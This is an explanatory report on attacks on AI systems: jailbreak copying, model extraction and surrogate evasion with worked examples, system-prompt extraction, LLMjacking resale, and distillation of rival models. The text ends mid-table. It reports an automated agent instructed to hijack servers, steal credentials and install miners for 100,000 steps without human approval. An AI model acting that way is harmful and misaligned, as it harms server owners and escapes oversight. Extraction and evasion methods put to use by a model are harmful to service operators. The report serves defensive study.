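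The researchers analysed 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. Of the attacks that had beaten them, players used 10.0% against somebody else within a week. The figure was 0.03% for similar attacks that were circulating at the time but that the player hadn't received. Much of that gap is unsurprising, because players could hardly copy a text they had never seen. A more interesting comparison is with the failed attacks that players did receive, which they seldom reused, including near misses where the model's reply had looked like a success.

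Victims also used what they learned to defend themselves. In 78% of breaches where the victim returned within a week, they changed their defence. Similar attacks then succeeded against them less often, by 24.5 percentage points relative to other players.

Players who were already attacking others did most of the copying, and there was little sign that receiving an attack turned peaceful players into attackers. Of the successful attacks of the main type, 23.2% were ones the player had received before first using them. If the same is true outside the game, publishing a jailbreak mostly helps people who already want one. Those people include the thief in the hospital example, who could copy the show-off's method to access patients' messages.

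The game is an imperfect guide to crime. Its rules allowed and rewarded attacks, the stolen money was imaginary, and the models date from 2023. Players also received the attacks personally, which may differ from seeing them on social media. Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether reports that describe a technique without giving the full text would help defenders while giving copiers less to use. A recognition-seeker might accept this because he could still get the credit, although a vague description makes a much less interesting post than a screenshot.

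### How the law treats the motive

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, someone who breaks into a computer and obtains information typically faces up to a year in prison for a first offence. The maximum rises to five years if their motive was commercial advantage or private financial gain. Some other circumstances also raise it, such as intending to commit a further crime.

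Wanting admiration doesn't raise the maximum sentence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but it isn't a defence, and neither is curiosity. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris released a self-spreading program that brought down much of the early internet, and Inie and colleagues repeat the account that he did it just to see whether it was possible. A jury convicted him under the Act in 1990. The appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove he meant to get into computers without permission, but not that he meant to do any damage. He received probation, community service and a fine.

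Since May 2022, the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must test for, investigate or correct a flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to improve security or safety. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the system's owner doesn't qualify, even if they call it research. A researcher who also wants fame can qualify, as long as they don't use the results mainly to become famous.

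A person who jailbreaks a public chatbot from his own account may not have broken into anything. He has probably broken the company's terms of use, but under the same policy that alone isn't enough for prosecutors to charge him. The company can still close his account or sue him. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers argued that this risk discourages independent testing of AI systems. They asked AI companies to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts.

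Such a promise would depend mostly on how people behave, because a company can check behavior more easily than motives. The show-off who posts his screenshot before telling the hospital would have a weak claim to protection. He would have a much stronger claim if he told the hospital and waited for a fix before posting, and he could enjoy the attention just as much.

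## How does one attack supply information for the next?

Reconnaissance is gathering information for a later attack. Attackers doing this keep their findings secret because the defender could use them too, whereas attackers who want recognition publish theirs. The most closely studied form of reconnaissance is model extraction (copying the target model) when the attacker uses the copy to plan another attack. Researchers have shown many times that this can work, but there is much less evidence that criminals do this.

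### A thief and a scout want different copies

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) begins with the question of why someone would copy a model, which is unusual in this field. A thief wants the copy itself so that he can stop paying for the service (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020, *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'*). A reconnaissance attacker wants to learn how the original behaves, including its mistakes, so that she can attack it or the people in its training data.

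The two therefore measure success differently. Let f(x) be the label that the target gives to an input x, g(x) the label that the copy gives, and y the correct label. Then:

accuracy = Pr[g(x) = y]

fidelity = Pr[g(x) = f(x)]

Accuracy is the chance that the copy gives the correct answer for an input, and fidelity is the chance that it gives the same answer as the target. In both cases, the input is drawn at random from those the attacker cares about.

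Suppose an email filter sorts ten messages. The first five are spam. The filter makes two mistakes, letting message 5 through and blocking message 6. Two attackers each make a copy of the filter.

| Message | Correct label | Target | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | spam | spam | spam | spam |
| 5 | spam | harmless | spam | harmless |
| 6 | harmless | spam | harmless | spam |
| 7–9 | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless |
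| 10 | harmless | harmless | harmless | spam |

Copy A has an accuracy of 10/10 and a fidelity of 8/10. Copy B has an accuracy of 7/10 and a fidelity of 9/10. Someone who wanted a free spam filter would choose copy A, which is more accurate than the original. A spammer would choose copy B because it reproduces the original's mistake on message 5, so he can learn from it what sort of spam gets through. If he relied on copy A, he would expect the filter to block message 5 and wouldn't send it.

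A single fidelity score doesn't show which inputs the copy and the target disagree on. A copy that disagreed with the filter only on message 5 would also score 9/10, but it would be useless to the spammer. Jagielski and colleagues found a similar problem when they copied a classifier of clothing pictures. Even with the exact training data, their imaginary attacker's copies agreed with the target on only 93.4% of ordinary test pictures. On pictures altered to fool the target, which matter more to a reconnaissance attacker, agreement fell to 67.1%.

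The copies differed because training involves random choices, such as the parameters' starting values and the order of the examples, so two models trained on the same data make somewhat different mistakes. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) still cites 93.4% as the highest figure such an attacker achieved, but the limit depends on the task. In another of Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, copies of a model that read house numbers reached 97.6%.

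The house-number experiment also shows that stealing a model can take few queries. With 250 queries, the researchers trained a copy that was right 95.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the original. But they assumed that the thief already had more than 73,000 suitable pictures and lacked only the labels.

### Copying a small model exactly

Some models are so simple that an attacker can work out every parameter. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed how to do this for logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no decisions.

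Suppose a spam filter looks at three features of an email: the number of links (x₁), the number of times the recipient has replied to the sender before (x₂), and the number of attachments (x₃). The filter multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant b, and converts the total into a probability p that the email is spam:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b))

The attacker doesn't know the three weights or b. But if the filter returns p, she can reverse the conversion:

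ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

She chose the features and has seen p, so this is a linear equation with four unknowns. Four queries give her four equations, which are enough as long as none of them follows from the others. The easiest choice is a blank email and three emails, each with a different feature.

| Query (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Returned p | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
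| (0, 0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1.0 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.7311 | 1.0 | w₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.1192 | −2.0 | w₂ = −1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₃ = 0.5 |

She now has the whole model and can calculate its answer for any email. If the filter blocks everything with a probability above 0.5, it will block an email with one link, which scores 0.73. If the recipient had replied to the sender twice before, the same email would score only 0.27. A spammer who knew this might strike up a conversation before sending the link.

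Copying a model with d features takes d + 1 queries, however much data its owner used to train it. On the data sets that Tramèr and colleagues tried, this came to 41 queries on average and never more than 113, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. They also copied models hosted by Amazon and BigML, though they had trained these models in their own accounts.

### What makes copying harder

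A service can make copying harder by rounding the probabilities it returns, which introduces an error into each of the attacker's equations. If the filter returns 0.73 instead of 0.7311, the left side of her equation is 0.995 instead of 1, which hardly matters. The error is much larger near 0 and 1. For example, 0.9997 rounds to 1.00, which makes the left side infinite. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places didn't protect models of this general type. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than an attack without probabilities.

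If the service returns only "spam" or "harmless", each query tells the attacker only whether the total is above or below zero, so she has to search for emails right on the border. The search took about 2,050 queries on average, roughly 50 times as many as before. Another method trains a copy on carefully chosen queries, and the copy matched the original on more than 99% of inputs after an average of 827 queries.

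Neural networks are even harder to copy because they pass the input through layers of connected units and the equations are no longer linear. Tramèr and colleagues used 11,125 queries to make a nearly perfect copy of a network with only 2,225 parameters.

Jagielski and colleagues found a more exact method for networks with one hidden layer of units between the input and the output. Each unit is either on or off. If the attacker changes the input steadily in one direction, the output changes at a steady rate until one of the units switches. The attacker can then work out that unit's weights, up to a scaling factor, from the change in slope at that point. This method produced a copy of a 100,000-parameter network that agreed with the original on 99.98% of test inputs. It took about 1.2 million queries and needed outputs with many decimal places, so adding noise or returning only labels would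 have defeated it. The researchers also proved that copying some networks exactly would take an impossibly large number of queries.

These restrictions do much less to stop a thief. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a large 1,000-category image classifier on its answers. The copies were about as accurate when the classifier returned only its top five probabilities as when it returned all 1,000. Hiding most of a model's output may therefore hinder a scout who wants an exact copy but do little to stop a competitor who wants a useful one.

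### Rehearsing on the copy

A copy of a model is useful for reconnaissance because the attacker can query it for free without being seen. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on a face recogniser trained on pictures of 40 people. An existing attack could reconstruct one person's face with about 20,600 queries, so reconstructing all 40 would take around 800,000. They instead used 41,216 queries, about a twentieth as many, to copy the model, and then reconstructed all the faces from the copy.

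For a single face, however, copying the model first would have doubled the number of queries. Such preparation suits an attacker with many victims better than someone like the snoop in the hospital example, who is interested in only one councillor.

The attacker can also use a copy of the target model to prepare an evasion attack. She alters inputs until the copy gets them wrong, then sends them to the target. This often works even if the two models are built quite differently, because an input that causes errors in one model tends to cause errors in others trained for the same task, a property researchers call transfer.

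Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, tested transfer on commercial services that trained models for their customers. They began with about a hundred pictures of handwritten digits, had the target label them, and trained a surrogate on the answers. They then found which changes to each picture would most affect the surrogate's output, applied those changes to make new pictures, and had the target label those too. Each round doubled the number of pictures. They used only the labels, even when a service also returned probabilities.

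Finally, they altered 10,000 pictures to fool each surrogate and sent them to the target. The table shows how many the target misclassified.

| Service | Queries to train the surrogate | Neural network as surrogate | Logistic regression as surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% |
| Amazon | 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% |
| Google | 800 | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| Google | 6,400 | 97.17% | 92.05% |

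A third service, MetaMind, misclassified 84.24% after six rounds of queries.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, and they were never as alarming as they look. The alterations could change each pixel by 30% of the range from black to white, which is a lot even if people can still read the digit. Smaller changes transferred much less well. In a test on a model the researchers had trained, 85% of the altered pictures transferred when the limit was 50%, but only 22% when it was 25%. The researchers had also set up the commercial models in their own accounts, with no defences. When they trained their own model to resist alterations of up to 30%, only 1.3% of such attacks transferred to it.

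The surrogates worked even when they were poor copies. The researchers trained one on 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, and it read only 67% of the test digits correctly, yet MetaMind's model misclassified up to 78.72% of the pictures altered to fool that surrogate. Jagielski and colleagues made nearly exact copies, and all the pictures altered to fool those copies also fooled the original. A rough copy is good enough for a spammer who sends a million emails and doesn't mind losing a fifth of them, but the hospital scout, who wants to make only a handful of queries on returning, needs a better one.

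Whether an attack transfers also depends on the models and on what the attacker wants. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), which describes the same experiments on Amazon and Google in more detail, reports that surrogates matched 77–83% of the labels from most types of model but only 48% of those from a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), attacks meant to produce a particular wrong answer rarely transfer. This gives little protection to spam filters and malware detectors, which usually have only one possible wrong answer. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) adds that attacks don't always transfer, and that researchers don't fully understand why they do.

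### Copying and transfer since then

Some of the old obstacles have weakened. At a cryptography conference in 2025, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues presented a way to recover the weights of deeper networks from labels alone. They used it on a network with four hidden layers and nearly a million parameters, whereas a chatbot may have hundreds of billions. In 2024, Carlini and another group recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI language models for less than $20, but not the other layers.

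An attacker may not need to copy a chatbot to prepare an attack on it, because she can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and practise on that. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues developed jailbreaks on open models and tried them on commercial ones. They reported a success rate of 66% against Google's PaLM 2 but about 2% against Anthropic's Claude 2, so attackers can't count on a jailbreak that works on one model working on another.

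Training a copy of the target may help an attacker find jailbreaks that also work on the target. In 2025 Rico Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks transferred better between models that process harmless text in similar ways, and that training one model on another's answers to harmless questions increased transfer. The hospital scout does much the same when she trains a surrogate on the chatbot's answers about appointments, and her questions contain nothing for a filter to block. But the experiments used open models, and a commercial chatbot may have separate filters that the surrogate doesn't reproduce.

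### The Proofpoint case

The best-known example involving a commercial product is an attack on the security company Proofpoint's email filter. In 2019 two security researchers, Will Pearce and Nick Landers, noticed that the filter wrote its scores into the headers of emails, the technical details most people never look at. They collected these scores and trained their own model to predict them. They studied the copy to learn what raised or lowered an email's score, and could then write emails that scored better with the real filter.

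The attack required little access because the filter gave numerical scores to anyone who received an email through it. These scores are more useful to an attacker than a verdict of spam or harmless, for the same reason that probabilities are more useful than labels in the logistic-regression example. According to the flaw's CVE entry, an attacker could use the method to deliver malicious emails.

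The case shows that the whole sequence, from collecting outputs to getting better scores from the real filter, can work on a product that companies rely on. It is weak evidence about criminals, because Pearce and Landers were professional testers who presented their work at a hacker conference.

### What else a scout collects

Much of the information that helps with a later attack comes from outside a model's parameters, for example from its system instructions. A chatbot usually has these instructions, which its developer writes and the model receives before each conversation. They may list forbidden topics, describe internal procedures, or contain a password that someone carelessly left there. In February 2023 a student, Kevin Liu, got Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to reveal its instructions and posted them online, where anyone who wanted to get round the rules could read them.

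It also helps the thief to know which tools the hospital's chatbot can use. He has little to gain from a jailbreak if the chatbot only answers questions from a set of leaflets, but a jailbreak could be very valuable if it can look up patients' records or send emails, and he will know what to try to make it do.

An attacker can also learn roughly where the chatbot's limits are by comparing the requests it answers with those it refuses. If the wording or timing of the refusals varies, she may also learn whether the model or a separate filter blocked a request. A developer can make this harder by using the same refusal message in every case. Spammers on Facebook have similar trouble working out which layer of defence blocked them.

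Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, are often the most useful information an attacker finds, because they let the attacker log in without fooling anything. An access token lets one program connect to another without a password. In August 2025 intruders used access tokens stolen from Drift, a sales chatbot owned by Salesloft, to enter the customer databases of hundreds of other companies. Google's investigators reported that the intruders searched the data they took for passwords and cloud access keys, and judged that collecting these was the intruders' main aim.

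The intruders were in Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where companies store their code, between March and June. They later got into Drift's cloud systems, where they obtained the tokens. Each break-in gave them the means for another, and they never needed to copy or trick the chatbot's model.

### Do criminals copy models to prepare attacks?

Criminals do test their attacks before using them. From 2009 to 2016, a service called Scan4You let people check whether antivirus programs would detect their malware, without alerting the programs' makers. According to US prosecutors, one customer tested malware there that thieves later used to steal about 40 million payment card numbers. A US court sentenced one of the operators to 14 years in prison in 2018, and police shut down a similar service, AVCheck, in May 2025. Like a surrogate model, Scan4You gave attackers a private place to practise,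 but they didn't need to build a surrogate because the service ran the real antivirus programs.

There is much less evidence of criminals copying a model to attack it. Jagielski and colleagues describe the reconnaissance attacker as a possibility and don't claim to have found one. Tramèr, Papernot and their colleagues attacked models they had set up themselves. Companies accuse rivals of copying their language models, but the rivals presumably want the models' abilities, which makes this theft rather than reconnaissance. Symantec's decoy recorded strangers probing what looked like an AI service, but some may only have wanted free access.

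This lack of evidence is hard to interpret. If a spammer used a surrogate well, the only sign might be an email that got through the filter, and plenty get through anyway. But copying is probably rare, because attackers usually have an easier option. A phisher can open an account protected by the same filter and see which of his messages arrive. Someone who wants a jailbreak can use a published one.

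Copying a model makes the most sense when it is closed to outsiders and seldom changes, and when failed attacks on it have serious consequences for the attacker. A bank's fraud detector might qualify if one suspicious payment can freeze the account. Banks rarely publish details of how criminals got past their detectors, so outside researchers would struggle to find out whether anyone has copied one.

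## How do criminals make money from stolen AI access and data?

Criminals often steal access to AI models, though they may rarely copy a model in order to attack it. A company that builds software on a language model usually pays by the amount of text the model processes. Each request includes an API key, which works like a long password and identifies the customer to charge, so anyone who obtains the key can use the model at that customer's expense. The security company Sysdig named this LLMjacking in 2024, after cryptojacking, in which hackers use other people's computers to produce cryptocurrency. The term also covers running models on hijacked computers.

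Some of these crimes bring in money, while others only save the criminal an expense.

| Route | Who pays the criminal | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reselling accounts and keys | People who want cheap or anonymous access | The account's owner, who gets the bill |
| Running models on a victim's servers | Nobody, but the criminal saves the cost of computing | The servers' owner |
| Mining cryptocurrency | The cryptocurrency network, in coins the criminal can sell | The servers' owner |
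| Selling prompts, chats or training data | Whoever wants the data | The company, and the people the data is about |
| Extortion | The victim | The victim |

### Reselling access

In September 2026, John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told the Financial Times that LLMjacking had risen markedly that year. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, which reported on the article, Google's researchers found sellers on underground markets offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. Some sellers promised free replacement credentials if the provider blocked the first account.

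Google's investigators reported in November that one set of criminals breaks into companies' cloud accounts while another runs "LLM Mixers", services that pool stolen access and sell subscriptions to it. One of these services, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026). A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250.

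Someone supplying Jet Night with stolen keys made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, leaving one company with a bill of nearly $1 million. At that rate of almost $2 a request, a subscriber's $60 payment would cover about 30 requests. These figures support the view of Google's investigators that the service can only make a profit with stolen keys.

The victim's loss is a poor measure of what the criminals earned. Jet Night would have to sell about 16,700 monthly subscriptions to take in $1 million, and the victim's bill doesn't show how many it sold.

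Requests sent through a stolen account can be good evidence that access to it is being resold. In May 2026 an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests through one company's account in two minutes. They varied in length and went to several models, a mixture that one person working on one project would be unlikely to produce. The security company CrowdStrike concluded that many came from paying customers, as Business Standard's *LLMJacking* reports.

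Some sellers don't need to break in, because many organisations leave their AI servers open to the internet. Early in 2026, two security firms counted 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models, according to Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026). Pillar Security traced a supply chain from the search for open servers to commercial resale. The marketplace in that chain offered access to more than 30 providers at 40–60% off, Techzine reports, and took cryptocurrency or PayPal.

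The buyers may want something different from the thieves. In 2024 researchers at the security company Permiso leaked a key to a decoy account, which then received more than 75,000 prompts in two days. SC Media reports that the prompts apparently came from a sexual role-play chatbot service. Other resellers disguise what they're selling. Google found that Xanthorox, sold to criminals as an independent model, relied on jailbroken commercial ones. An investigator who reads the prompts in a victim's logs will therefore learn what the customers wanted, but the thief may only have wanted their subscription fees.

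### How can anyone sell at 97% off?

The most expensive ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions for individuals cost up to $200 a month. At the largest discount Google found, the price is:

$200 × (1 − 0.97) = $6

A seller who bought each subscription at full price would lose $194 on every sale. Promising to replace blocked accounts reduces the profit further. If the provider blocks each account after about a week, a customer needs four a month. If each account costs the seller *c*, the monthly profit per customer is $6 − 4*c* before other expenses, so the seller makes a profit only if an account costs less than $1.50.

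Stolen credentials can be that cheap because thieves collect them in bulk. Google's researchers found one criminal server managing more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and similar secrets, some for AI services, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

A $6 price doesn't prove that the seller stole the account, though. If 34 people shared one honestly bought subscription and paid $6 each, the seller would collect $204 and make a small profit, although the customers would soon hit the usage limits. A seller might also open accounts with stolen payment cards, or take the $6 and deliver nothing. The 97% discount is also the biggest and may be far from typical, since Jet Night's price is only 40–76% below the legitimate ones.

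Average prices for AI accounts on underground markets more than doubled in 2026, according to SecurityBrief US, and buyers particularly wanted Gemini, Claude and coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin. The obvious explanation is that demand grew faster than supply, but sellers may instead have begun offering better accounts. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy* reports that Jamie Collier, an adviser in Google's threat intelligence group, told journalists that criminals pay little for a private account but more for a company's. Selling a larger share of company accounts would therefore raise the average price even if the price of each kind stayed the same.

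### A resale network in court

In December 2024 Microsoft sued the members of a network it calls Storm-2139, alleging that they had used API keys stolen from its customers to get into its Azure OpenAI service, which hosts OpenAI's models. Some members wrote the software for this, and others supplied it to users at different service levels and prices. The users generated images that the service was supposed to block, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

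A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the network depended on. In February 2025 the company named four people, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, whom it accused of developing or supplying the tools. By then some suspected members had emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another.

The civil complaint is unusually good evidence of how a resale network divides its work, but it gives only one side's account. Assigning a single motive to the whole network would be misleading, because the suppliers were selling access while their users wanted the images.

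### Mining cryptocurrency

Mining cryptocurrency spares a criminal the work of reselling access, which involves finding customers and dealing with their complaints when a key stops working. A hijacked computer performs calculations for the network that runs a currency such as Monero, and the network automatically pays the miner in coins. On an ordinary server, the electricity and equipment often cost more than the coins are worth, so mining makes sense mainly when somebody else pays those costs.

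Mining cryptocurrency on stolen computing power earns criminals far less than it costs their victims. In 2022, Sysdig estimated that a group called TeamTNT had earned about $8,100 from mining that cost its victims more than $430,000, or roughly $1 for every $53 the victims lost.

AI servers are good targets for cryptocurrency mining because many have powerful processors. Akamai's *Decentralized Threat* describes an attacker who reached a decoy AI server and tried to install a miner limited to half the processor's capacity, apparently so that the owner wouldn't notice. A break-in can serve more than one purpose. Microsoft (2026) describes the compromise of an AI gateway, a program that handles an organisation's requests to various models and often stores the keys for them. The attackers both harvested secrets and installed a miner.

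Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking from now on, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. That seems plausible for criminals who can find buyers, but LLMjacking also attracts attention faster. Victims are more likely to notice a $100,000 charge in a single day than a cryptominer running at half capacity, which may go undetected for months.

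### What Symantec's decoy caught

Symantec's decoy AI service had received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses by the time the company published its findings in October 2026. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that most were attempts to identify the available models, use stolen keys, or find exposed configuration files.

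Symantec didn't say how many attackers were behind this total, and a single automated scanner can send thousands of requests. Any server on the internet also receives a lot of traffic that has nothing to do with AI. Another decoy received more than 113,000 requests in a month, but only 23% were aimed at AI, according to Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them*. In its last week there were 175 active attempts to hijack the model.

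Symantec found an automated tool whose operators mistook the decoy for a working model and sent it their complete instructions. The instructions were to look for vulnerable servers, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency miners, continuing for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human.

The tool was designed so that the owner of the hijacked model would pay for planning the attacks, while miners running on other people's servers would produce coins for the operators. The operators could sell the stolen credentials or try to use them to access more models. Using someone else's model also kept the operators anonymous and avoided the bans that a provider would impose on their own accounts.

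Written instructions to install miners are much stronger evidence of a financial motive than most break-ins provide. The decoy never carried them out, so they don't show whether the plan worked. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec gave no figure for successful compromises, so the operators' earnings can't be worked out from this.

### Selling prompts, chats and training data

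There is less evidence of a market for stolen AI data than for stolen access. Google's September report describes attackers targeting companies' proprietary models, prompts, source code and research, according to Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous*. But an intruder who takes a company's prompts may be a spy who will never sell them. A rival firm that bought stolen training data would also take a serious legal risk, and it may be able to get much of what it wants through distillation, which requires only a model's answers.

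Chats contain passwords, addresses and embarrassing secrets that more ordinary criminals can use. In early 2025 a hacker offered to sell data from OmniGPT, a service that gives people access to several chatbots. The hacker claimed to have more than 34 million lines of conversation and the contact details of 30,000 users, and reportedly wanted only $100. OmniGPT didn't publicly confirm the theft, so the data may not have been what the hacker claimed.

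If the offer was genuine, the low price makes sense, because most chats are worthless to a criminal and the buyer has to find the useful ones. But if even one line in a million contained a working API key, the buyer would get 34 keys for $100. Some people also buy chats unintentionally, because a stolen chatbot account usually comes with its owner's saved conversations.

### Extortion

An extortionist doesn't need to find a buyer for stolen data, because the victim already has a reason to pay. In March 2026 Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to produce training data for AI developers, confirmed a security incident after the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen its data. Mercor linked the incident to a tampered version of LiteLLM, a widely used AI gateway. It didn't confirm everything the group claimed to have, but Meta, one of its customers, paused their work together. This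 sort of data gives an extortionist a lot of leverage because it can reveal how a developer trains its models, and the victim may lose customers if it leaks.

Criminals can also use AI training as a threat when they extort money. In 2025 a group called LunaLock attacked Artists&Clients, a website where people commission artwork, and demanded $50,000. It threatened to publish the stolen data and submit the artists' work to AI companies for training if the site didn't pay. The threat could frighten artists even though an AI company might well have refused the work.

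A real case similar to the hospital example happened at Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, where a hacker stole records. In 2020 he demanded a large ransom from the company, and then about €200 each from individual patients. In 2024 a Finnish court sentenced Aleksanteri Kivimäki to more than six years in prison for the crimes.

The same method would work with what people confide to a chatbot, although no AI was involved in this case. About 33,000 patients were affected, so if 1% had paid €200 each, the hacker would have collected €66,000. The other 99% would have paid nothing but still lived with the fear that someone might read their notes.

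### Stolen computing power without a financial motive

Some intruders want to use the computing power themselves rather than sell access to it. Google's analysts call the cost of good models and powerful computers one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI. In one intrusion, a suspected financially motivated attacker ran a group of AI agents from a victim's cloud account and compromised thousands of credentials in less than six hours. The attacker could then sell those credentials.

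A criminal who steals computing may save much less than the victim is billed. If they use $100,000 worth but would have bought only $500 worth with their own money, they have saved $500.

Espionage groups may also steal computing power to run AI. Google suspects that UNC6508, a China-linked espionage group, installed an open-weight model in cloud systems it had already broken into. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) explains that this let the group use its victims' computing power and avoid some of the monitoring done by commercial AI services. The group has targeted academic, medical and military research organisations in North America, sometimes staying in their networks for more than a year. It probably cared more about their research than about saving money on computing.

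Other attackers may run up a bill just to hurt the victim. CrowdStrike calls this "cost harvesting" and distinguishes it from LLMjacking, in which the attacker has a use for the model. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because a careless reseller can run up as large a bill as a saboteur. An investigator would need to check what the requests were for and whether anyone was using the answers.

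Signs that an attacker has customers, such as subscription plans or a mixture of unrelated requests, are much stronger evidence of a financial motive than stolen computing power alone. Even cryptocurrency mining can be a misleading sign of motive. In 2020 Microsoft reported that Bismuth, a state-backed espionage group, had installed miners on its victims' computers. The miners earned some money, but they also made the intrusion look like ordinary crime, which defenders tend to treat as less urgent.

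## Why do companies copy rivals' models through their public interfaces?

Some of the customers for resold access to AI models are companies building their own models. They send a rival's model a huge number of questions and train their own model on the answers, which is usually quicker and cheaper than producing the same material themselves. In 2026 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and three US government agencies all complained about this, mostly about Chinese companies. There is good evidence that it happens, but it's much less clear how much the copiers gain from it. The US agencies' account also contains dates that can't be right.

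### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at fixing bugs in programs. It starts by choosing a large collection of buggy programs to use as tasks. If it doesn't have enough, it can ask a rival's model to write more.

The company then sends each program to the rival's model and saves the repaired version, along with as much of the reasoning as it can get. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and this "chain of thought" is good training material because it shows how to reach the answer. Developers often hide it for that reason, so copiers look for other ways to get the reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that asked its model, Claude, to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

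The company then filters what it has collected by running the repaired programs and throwing away duplicates and any that still fail. Copiers can get the rival's model to do some of this cleaning too, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS.

Finally, the company trains its own model, known as the student. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and it gives each possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the student's parameters θ to reduce this total:

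L(θ) = −[ln p_θ(y₁ | x) + ln p_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

Here x is the faulty program, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the rival's answer. If the student gives a 1% chance to the token that came next, that token adds 4.6 to the total. Raising the chance to 50% cuts this to 0.7. After training on enough examples, the student tends to produce answers like the rival model's, even for programs that were not in those examples.

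A company can also have a rival's model score several answers from its own model, then train its own model to make the high-scoring answers more likely. Anthropic says DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used Claude this way.

Distillation is an ordinary technique when the model's owner allows it. Google, for example, makes its small, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). Helen Toner, who heads CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, says people mostly regard distillation by academics as legitimate too, as long as the academics aren't building a commercial competitor.

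### What the copier gets

A company that copies a rival's model gets labelled data without paying experts to write it, and can skip some of the trial and error that went into the original. It also saves computing power, because the rival's computers produce the answers it trains on. This saving matters especially to Chinese companies, since US export controls limit their access to advanced chips.

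Distillation doesn't give the copier the original model's parameters, also called weights. Toner explains that stealing a leading model means obtaining a file that is probably several terabytes, which distillation can't do. A thief with the file could run and modify the original, whereas a distiller still has to build and train a model that is good enough to learn from the original's answers. The new model may also do badly on anything the copier never asked the original about. Like the thief who wants a free spam filter, the copier cares more about accuracy than fidelity, and doesn't need to reproduce the original's mistakes.

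The potential commercial gain is large. Fortune (2026) reports that Chinese companies made the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, at one point in mid-July. The crypto company Coinbase halved its AI spending by moving more of its staff to two Chinese models. Customers like these may not need the best model, and a company that is slightly behind can win them by charging much less.

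### The accusations of 2026

American companies had suspected this for some time. *OpenAI's Latest Rivals Are Getting Help From… OpenAI* (Palazzolo, December 2024) reported that researchers at OpenAI believed rivals were training on answers from its reasoning model, o1. The accusations became more detailed in 2026.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (12 February 2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of Google's Gemini models. The prompts told Gemini to keep its thinking in the same language as the user's question. The investigators inferred from the breadth of the questions that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it spotted the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. It didn't say who was responsible, but it attributed such attempts in general to researchers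 and private companies around the world.

On the same day, OpenAI sent a letter to the House of Representatives' committee on China accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reaching its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from. According to The News, OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers automatically.

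Anthropic followed on 23 February with the most specific report. It said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | Share of total | Some of what it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading of answers |
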